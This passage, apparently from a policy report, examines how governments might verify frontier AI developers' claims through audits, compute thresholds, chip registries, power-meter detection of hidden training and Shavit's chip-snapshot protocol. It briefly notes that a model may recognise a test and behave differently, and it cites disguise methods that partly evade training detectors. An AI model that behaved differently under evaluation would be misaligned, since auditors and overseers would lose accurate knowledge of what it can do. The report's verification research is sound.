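*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators face an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act early on thin evidence or wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime. It lets developers design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and the legislature can write better rules later.

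The argument for trusting developers with the design is good, but the first year's experience supports the rest of the reasoning less well. SB 53 gives California no inspectors and requires no audit, so officials mostly check a company's claims against other documents the company wrote. The law also produces evidence only about events that meet its definition of an incident. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a first step, and accept that California must strengthen its means of evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

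Experts with no connection to either the state or AI companies are hard to find. By the time the report appeared in November, one of its writers had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another had moved to Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. These moves don't undermine the report's reasoning, which anyone can check, but a state looking for independent auditors will recruit from the same small group.

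Newsom has since proposed much more verification. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), recommendations he published on 18 November would have the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and would require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. They are not yet law.

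### What California's new auditors can certify

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws to prepare for outside audits. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models as independent verification organizations.

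SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, although CBS News's headline suggests otherwise. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out such a requirement. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The state has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating auditors, though Newsom has ordered officials to speed up the work.

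A company that passes an audit under SB 813 gets no immunity from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An earlier version of the bill might have gone much further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models.

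The change affects the incentives that liability creates. Under a presumption of reasonable care, the developer in the worked example might have bought a $5 million certificate instead of a $300 million precaution and been nearly as well protected in court. As signed, SB 813 lets a developer offer the audit as evidence of care, and lets the victim respond with whatever the auditor missed. The wording mentions that an audit was performed but not its result, so a developer could cite an audit whose warnings it had ignored, although a competent opposing lawyer would then show the jury those warnings. Where strict liability applies, evidence of care would help the developer much less.

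BSA, a trade association of software companies, objected that SB 813 would favour particular methods before the science was mature, and questioned whether it would secure competent auditors. The first objection has some merit, since tests that seemed demanding in 2025 were often useless a year later. But the bill requires the state to review its criteria regularly, and without standards it would be even harder to tell which auditors are competent.

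In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a stricter bill, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that, and give the auditor unredacted material. The auditor would have to judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had complied with the law. Officials could order an extra audit after a critical incident, even one in which nobody was hurt.

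For three years, the draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. That would probably suspend much of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A government would gain better audits from this bargain only if Congress passed the audit provisions intact, and the Future of Privacy Forum considered the draft's prospects uncertain. *The power to stop a training run or a release* covers other federal proposals that use verification bodies, along with the powers those bodies would support.

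### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord contains no penalties.

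Under the Accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the results and makes sure any problems are fixed. The text, reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

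The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", a narrower question than whether they are good enough. Suppose a company intends to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and does so. Its controls are operating as intended, even though a dangerous action has a 99.9% chance of escaping review. The Accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

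On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the standards they are supposed to check against are due. That may be sensible if the auditors help to improve the standards, but it also gives the companies a chance to settle on standards they already meet.

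Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, which could allow deeper scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, instead of receiving a finished model for a few weeks before release, and so could see a risky decision while the company was still making it. AI Central reports that Amodei's essay also called for compulsory independent audits before deployment.

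OpenAI's agreement in November to give four outside evaluators access to its models and records is the clearest public progress on these pledges. Its value will depend on whether the evaluators can see training runs as well as finished models, publish unwelcome findings, and go to the government without the company's permission. Either company can end its arrangement, as Anthropic ended its pledge to pause.

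### What an audit can establish

"Audit" can mean a week spent reviewing some documents or a permanent presence inside the company. Brundage and colleagues divide this range into four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

How much an auditor can establish depends on its access. Suppose a company claims that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons before staff start using it. An auditor that sees only documents can confirm that the company has this rule and holds a dated test report for every model on its list, but can't tell whether the list is complete.

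Interviewing staff can reveal gaps that don't appear in the documents. An engineer may mention that one model went into use on a Friday and was first tested the following Monday. What the auditor learns depends heavily on whether they choose whom to interview and whether a manager is in the room. Staff can also be mistaken, or unaware of a project that another team kept secret.

An auditor with access to the model can repeat the company's tests and try stronger methods. It may find that the model answers dangerous requests it refused in the company's tests after a few more attempts. Retesting is often the only way to discover that a test was too weak. The auditor still has to confirm that it received the same model the staff use, and it faces the same difficulty as the developer if the model can recognize a test and behave differently.

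Auditors rarely have time to examine every record, so they can be misled even when the records are accurate. Suppose a company ran 200 tests and broke its own procedure in ten of them. An auditor who checks the records of 20 tests chosen at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten. If the company chooses the 20, that chance could be close to 100%.

If the developer trained the model further after the first tests, an auditor with continuous access could see the change and ask for new tests. But continuous access exposes more of the company's secrets, costs more, and may make auditors too friendly with the staff to ask awkward questions. Until audits at Brundage and colleagues' top level become feasible, a government can expect audits to be much better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate concealment.

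### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but the company still decides whom to hire next year, and an auditor with one or two very large clients can't easily afford to lose one. *Evidence from other hazardous industries* examines an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which suggests that environmental auditors report more honestly when the firms they inspect neither choose nor pay them.

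A small loss of independence can remove much of a report's value. Suppose one developer in five has a serious flaw in its safeguards, and auditors never raise false alarms. If an auditor finds and reports 60% of such flaws, a clean report lowers the chance that the audited developer has one from 20% to about 9%. If the auditor reports only 20% of them because it hopes for another contract, a clean report could have exactly the same wording but would lower the chance only to about 17%, which is hardly better than no audit.

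Officials could better judge an auditor's reliability if they saw its work, but most of these arrangements do not ensure this. Each organization designated under SB 813 must send California an annual report on its standards, methods and funding, but the report does not have to include its findings about any particular company. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The Accord does not commit any company to showing the findings to the government, although it states that the audits will give the public confidence.

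An auditor could give officials its full findings and publish only its conclusions, with a statement of what access it had, what period it covered and what the company refused to show it. Publishing a detailed account of how a model's safeguards failed would help people get past them, and a company might show less to an auditor who was going to publish everything. The Great American AI Act draft would require auditors to describe the materials they reviewed and any limits on their assessment, and to issue a supplement if later information called a favourable finding into question. An official would then know that "no serious problems found" gave little assurance if the auditor had spent three weeks reviewing only documents, with no access to models in training.

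## Finding large training runs

An auditor can examine only the training runs it knows about, so a government that doesn't want to rely on developers to disclose their runs has to detect them itself. Officials usually look for the computing involved, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and weeks of time.

### Why officials count computing

Advanced chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A government could therefore count nearly every new AI chip by watching a handful of factories. This would leave most of the electronics industry alone, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less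 than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of that speed, a cluster of 100,000 does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about 29. A cluster a tenth of the size would take about 29 days to pass the EU's threshold and more than nine months to pass the American one.

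According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the main strengths of compute thresholds include that training compute can be estimated in advance, measured by fairly authoritative methods and potentially checked by outsiders. The burden on industry is also small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

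### What developers have had to report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and about their cybersecurity and risk management. It covered planned as well as ongoing training, so officials could learn of a run before it began. The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations a second with fast connections between the chips. The example cluster, at full speed, would be exactly at that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. *The power to stop a training run or a release* covers pending bills that have their own size thresholds. California's SB 53 does not require developers to announce a run either.

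The EU's AI Act does require a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that its model will pass it. In the example, the notice would be due by the 17th day of the 90-day run at the latest. Because a run on 100,000 chips has to be planned, the developer would normally know before it started that the model would pass the threshold, and the Commission could know by then too. But the notice mainly establishes that the model is large enough for the rules to apply, and the developer's risk report normally follows only shortly before release.

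Both systems depend on developers' own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking whether reported figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. A fine may deter a company from lying, but only if the company expects to be caught.

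The difficulty of finding an undeclared run depends heavily on the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the example's speed, a single chip could reach 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. A government enforcing that limit would have to find individual machines, but with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP it could concentrate on some of the largest buildings in the world.

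### Who has the chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Officials must account for what known data centres are doing and establish that nobody has a large hidden one.

A chip registry would help with both by recording each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. No government has a complete one, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those would still be enough for ten clusters like the one in the example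 if one owner held them all. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to the buildings that house them, although it was looking only for large sites.

Smuggling makes a registry less reliable because smuggled chips are not where the registry lists them. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have reached countries subject to American export controls. One remedy is to have each chip answer coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The system relies on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

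Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so they can bill them. Ansari considers these records usable now. Identity checks would also record who controls the customer and its stated purpose for the chips. The 2023 order required such checks on foreign customers, but Ansari rates a wider system as near-term because cloud companies would have to share information. A customer that divides its work among several providers may look small to each of them. Neither billing records nor identity checks cover a developer that owns its chips.

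Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately, a point made by Ansari and by Scher and Thiergart. The obstacles are access and labour, since an inspector cannot be everywhere and learns little about what the chips do between visits. Ansari gives no error rates for registries, identity checks or inspections, so an official relying on them would not know how often they miss violations.

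### Hidden data centres

Inspectors also need to know where a site is. Satellite images can reveal a large one, mainly by its cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100 chips draw 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. A site that size would be a building of some 2,000 square metres with a row of large cooling towers, which is an unusual combination. At a tenth of that power, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

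Koopmanschap and Barten draw partly on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But the limit it suggests is a problem for the EU, because a site with 10,000 chips, at the edge of reliable detection, could exceed the EU's threshold in a month.

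Electricity records have a similar limit, and heavy use has more innocent explanations. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts, five times what the example's 100,000 chips would draw. A high, steady load gives an inspector a reason to visit a site, but does not show that it contains AI chips.

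All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues suggest also using whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

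### Telling training from other work

Once officials have located the chips, they need to know whether the chips are training a model or doing permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but the operators of those data centres were not trying to deceive anyone. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. A regulator would need that rate before acting on an alarm.

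Researchers have since published relevant figures, though none from a large working data centre. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Across nine types of chip, their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. When they disguised training in ways that were new to the classifier, it detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest cases.

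Hidden training should be rare, so a classifier with a 3% error rate could still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose officials check 1,000 workloads, of which ten are undeclared training that nobody has disguised. The classifier would probably catch all ten but also wrongly flag about 30 others, so three in four alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call or an inspection, but not if it leads to a fine. Officials would also need to trust the readings, which come from hardware that the operator controls.

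A meter outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. They could distinguish between training, ordinary use of AI models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught at least 98% of training under even the hardest disguise, but only after they added a rule designed for that disguise. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, and a regulator would not want to put a probe on each.

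*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs with a single power meter for the whole building. In a large run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, and simpler tests that look for one fixed frequency lose track of it. The paper uses a method from sonar that follows the drift. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data.

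This partly fills the gap that Ansari found. But the researchers chose the 1% false-alarm rate themselves, then used simulated power traces to measure how many training runs they could detect at that rate. The rate would hold in a real building only if its ordinary work resembled the simulation. Some ordinary work, such as processing questions in large batches, also has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm.

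A false-alarm rate of 1% every five minutes would give a single innocent data centre nearly three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings works much better, with only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run. The combined test caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, and in small experiments that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model. If these results carry over to real data centres, a cheap meter would make secret training both risky and expensive. Kimpson and colleagues warn that energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power use without slowing training, though the equipment would cost money to buy and run.

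### Accounting for chip-hours

The rhythm shows that training is probably taking place, but not how much. That matters if the operator is allowed to do small training runs but not large ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a bookkeeping method for checking this. The data centre's operator declares what each chip did, an inspector confirms as much of the record as possible, and the operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

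The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million of them, so an inspector could rule one out by confirming how a little over two-thirds of the hours were used. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ makes the work much harder, as it does with hidden sites, because a run that size takes only 7 million chip-hours and the inspector would have to confirm about 97% of the total.

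A power meter alone can't verify that the declared work accounts for all the computing done. Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits the amount of computing, but the energy per operation varies with the chip's voltage, the data and the precision of the numbers. An operator could do the declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this effect on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, the power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chips could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed one because chips work faster with less precise numbers. It is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule the researchers constructed hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

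With the most favourable set of extra checks, including repeating some of the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to the example, about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations could still go unnoticed in 90 days. An official could rule out a hidden run above the American threshold but not one above the EU's. Repeating declared work has its own difficulties, which are covered in *Checking what happens inside a training run*. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues said in 2025 that many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

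### What a threshold misses

Even perfect records of computing use would measure only the size of a training run, and danger depends on what the model can do. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, but that relationship changes. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. At fourfold growth, a run that was the world's largest when it passed a fixed threshold would be a sixteenth the size of the largest run two years later. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

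As algorithms improve, training runs can produce dangerous abilities with less computing and so fall below a fixed threshold. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a dangerous ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ within four years. Officials can lower the threshold to keep up, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to review it every couple of months. But each reduction brings in more companies and smaller sites, where undeclared runs are hardest to find.

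A developer can also build on computing that somebody else has done. In distillation, it trains a small model on the answers of a larger one and gets some of the larger model's abilities with much less computing. Training an existing model further can have a similar effect. A rule that counts only the latest run would miss the computing behind the original model, but counting that computing too requires records the developer may not have.

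Since 2024, developers have also improved models a great deal through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer before they answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many thresholds were written before these methods became important and would have missed reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier. A sensible rule would count reinforcement learning as part of the training run, which would close some of this gap. But using more computing after training can also make a model more capable without adding to its training total.

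Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. An official who ranked the two by training compute would therefore probably have put GPT-4.5 first, although it is older and generally less capable. The estimate doesn't show that GPT-5 fell below a legal threshold.

Thresholds and inspections become harder to apply when a run takes place at many sites. Training once needed all its chips close together, because they exchange so much data. According to Ansari, start-ups have now trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so this doesn't prove that a frontier run could be done that way. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators to spread their runs across sites, and that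 governments might then have to monitor fairly small data centres. This is partly why they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, because they use training compute only as what Scholefield and colleagues call an "initial filter". Officials examine the models that cross the threshold and rely on tests to judge whether they are dangerous. The filter may include some harmless models without doing much harm. It is more serious when the filter misses dangerous models trained with less compute, which is likely to happen more often as algorithms improve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that governments should not use training compute alone.

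### Thresholds for companies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends regulating the company instead of the model. Frontier models change faster than the companies that develop them, and future models may learn continuously, which would make it unclear when one training run ends and another begins. If the law covered everything a frontier company did, it would still apply to a small but capable model that took less computing to train than its predecessor, and to a model that only the company's staff used. Officials would also have less reason to argue about which operations count towards the total computing used in training.

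Direct monitoring needs its own test to decide which companies it covers. The revenue test in American state laws exempts small firms that could not afford the paperwork, but revenue measures past sales. A new company with wealthy investors could rent 100,000 chips before it had any customers. A test based on spending for research or computing would cover that company sooner, if somebody checked its accounts.

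Company thresholds and compute thresholds work fairly well together. A government could place continuing duties on the few developers it already knows, whatever the size of their next model, and use chip records and cloud accounts to look for others. It would still need to decide how much computing an unknown customer can use before attracting attention, but setting that level too high would no longer let a well-known developer train a dangerous model without supervision.

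## Checking what happens inside a training run

Suppose officials have found the example's 90-day run on 100,000 chips. The developer tells them that it trained the model on a particular set of data, that it left out detailed papers on dangerous pathogens, as a hypothetical law requires, and that the finished model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. An inspector has to check whether the developer described the run truthfully, whether the run followed the rules, and whether the model is safe.

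### A true declaration, a lawful run and a safe model

A developer can describe its training run honestly and still have broken a rule against training on certain papers, in which case its own records will list them. It can also obey the rule and still produce a dangerous model, because the model might work out much of what those papers contain from ordinary textbooks. Baker and colleagues make this point about numerical rules. An inspector might establish that a model was trained with fewer than a set number of operations, or scored below a set level on a risk test, but someone still has to show that those limits prevent the harm.

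A good test result also doesn't show that the developer described the run truthfully. The developer may have given the testers a different model, or trained the same one further after the test. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties in checking test results is making sure testers have the right model.

### Shavit's protocol

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of its training without trusting the developer. He assumes that the developer would break a rule if it could still appear to comply, and that government hackers might help it.

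The protocol starts on the chips, each of which holds a slice of the weights because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip would pause it and copy its slice to the developer's own storage. The timing is random because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The chip, or a server that the inspectors trust, would keep only a hash of the copy, a short code calculated from it. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but any change to the copy would give a different hash, so the developer cannot alter the copy later without detection.

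Inspectors would then choose chips at random from a registry of owners. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for physical tampering. One chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If a company owns 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run slightly above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. For a run at about the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would need to check 771 a year. These figures apply to runs that go on to twice the threshold, because a snapshot from before the threshold doesn't show a violation when the developer could still have stopped in time.

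He also estimated what it would take to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take some 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. More inspections are needed as the world's total computing power grows, because a run of a given size is easier to hide among more chips.

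A slice of weights means little by itself, so for each hash the developer has to supply a record of the training that produced it, including the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Training from the same starting point with the same settings and data produces nearly the same weights every time, so it should be very hard to invent a history that ends in exactly the slice the chip recorded.

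Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only some segments, each running from one saved copy of the model to the next. They would load the earlier copy, train it on the recorded data and compare the result with the later copy. Small hardware differences prevent a perfect match, so inspectors would accept a result that was close enough.

The check would take place on a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connections. At first the developer would hand over only hashes of its records. Later it would bring the records into the cluster, where programs would confirm that the records match the hashes, rerun the chosen segments of training and check the run against the rules. The inspector would learn whether the run passed without seeing the data.

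The snapshots matter as much as the repeated segments because they show whether the record matches what the chips were doing. Repeating segments can show that the record describes a real training run, but a developer could submit a perfect record of a harmless model while training a dangerous one on the same chips.

### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments break a rule, k random checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1% of segments break a rule, checking 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance.

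The computing needed for checks depends on the length of the segments. If the example run has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 would take 3,000 chips 90 days, or 3% of the computing used in the original run. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed for each check, but the developer would have to store more copies of the model, each of which can take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

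The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the inspectors will choose, and that it has committed to the record before they choose. It also assumes that a check always detects a violation. If checks catch only half of the bad segments they examine, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, instead of 95%. The formula covers only the segments in the record, so it does not apply to a run that the developer left out.

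Sampling can easily miss small violations. If the developer misreported one segment in 10,000, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it, and a short burst of training on the forbidden papers might be all the developer wanted. If the papers are in the record, inspectors can look for them with a program that searches all the recorded data without repeating any training. Sampling is meant to catch false records, and it works best when much of the record is false.

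### Weak points and progress since 2023

When Shavit wrote, nobody had proved that inspectors could reliably recognise a false training record. He adapted his method of repeating segments of a run from earlier work on proving who had trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. Detecting a false record is harder, because the developer knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing to fake a record than it used for the real run. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer that cheats could never be sure of passing.

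He would also have the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, so that it could not invent a false history to fit snapshots the chips had yet to take. The developer cannot fully do this for reinforcement learning, because much of the data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, which do not exist in advance. An inspector could save those attempts and repeat the weight updates, but would still have to confirm that the attempts really came from the model. This is a serious gap because so much of a frontier model's improvement now comes from reinforcement learning.

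Scientific work, such as climate modelling, also runs on these chips. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that chips commonly already have security features that could support such checks, because customers want protection from hackers. These features include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which shields data while the chip processes it. Older chips might instead get network taps, devices that record what chips send one another. But Baker and colleagues expected a determined state to be able to get round both kinds of check until there was substantial progress on many problems. These include detecting data designed to fool a check that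 repeats a segment of training, building trusted clusters, and making server cases that nobody can open unnoticed.

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that could be fitted beside an existing chip and save snapshots of the chip's memory. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. That forecast assumed a funded effort, and a government could not base an inspection on it. In 2026, the power-meter experiments described in *Finding large training runs* included one related check that repeated some of the declared work, but only for an older chip.

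### Government testers and what they could see in 2026

Scher and Thiergart argue that closer access can often make up for missing technology. A government with its own staff inside the developer would not have to wait for new chips. Its staff could test the copies of the model that the developer saves during the run. If one week's copy could not plan a cyberattack and the next week's could, the staff would know while much of the run remained. They could also read the logs to see when engineers changed the data, which safety alarms went off and who dismissed them.

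Officials could also ask two engineers separately why a run stopped for a day, and check whether their answers match. Baker and colleagues caution that interviews and whistleblowers may reveal little when the few people who know about a violation are loyal and good at lying.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to the announcement (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, EIN Presswire). Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do and not just how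 well its filters work. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use questions too dangerous to show a company.

This is better access than a published safety report gives outsiders. But the announcement describes tests of models and some sharing of information, and does not mention training data, logs or interviews with engineers. CAISI may therefore know a good deal about what a model can do but very little about how the developer trained it. This access also depends on the companies' consent. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had no permanent legal standing, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one.

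The UK's AI Security Institute also tests new American models. In September the White House wanted the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, because "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If the US did this, British officials would depend on the US government as well as on the developers. If the American review ran late, they might get a model only days before its release, or after it.

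### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models, mainly because of the danger of cyberattacks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of models.

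The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Those partners normally get the model before the public does, so officials could have a little longer than 30 days before general release. An earlier version of the executive order asked for up to 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

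Even 90 days would usually have come after most of the training. In the example, officials with a month's access before release might see a dangerous model but not the decisions that made it dangerous, and the developer's staff could already have been using it for weeks. The focus on hacking narrows the review further. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework for these tests. A model could pass them and still be good at designing pathogens, which CAISI would have to find out separately.

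The White House has not published its framework a month after completing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public cannot judge how well it works. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review the models it covers before release and may keep its test methods secret, but objects to secrecy about everything else. Nobody outside the process can say which abilities make a model "covered", when the 30 days start, what happens when they run out, or how a developer could appeal. The government had also not published its criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that had early access to restricted models. De Mooy also cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

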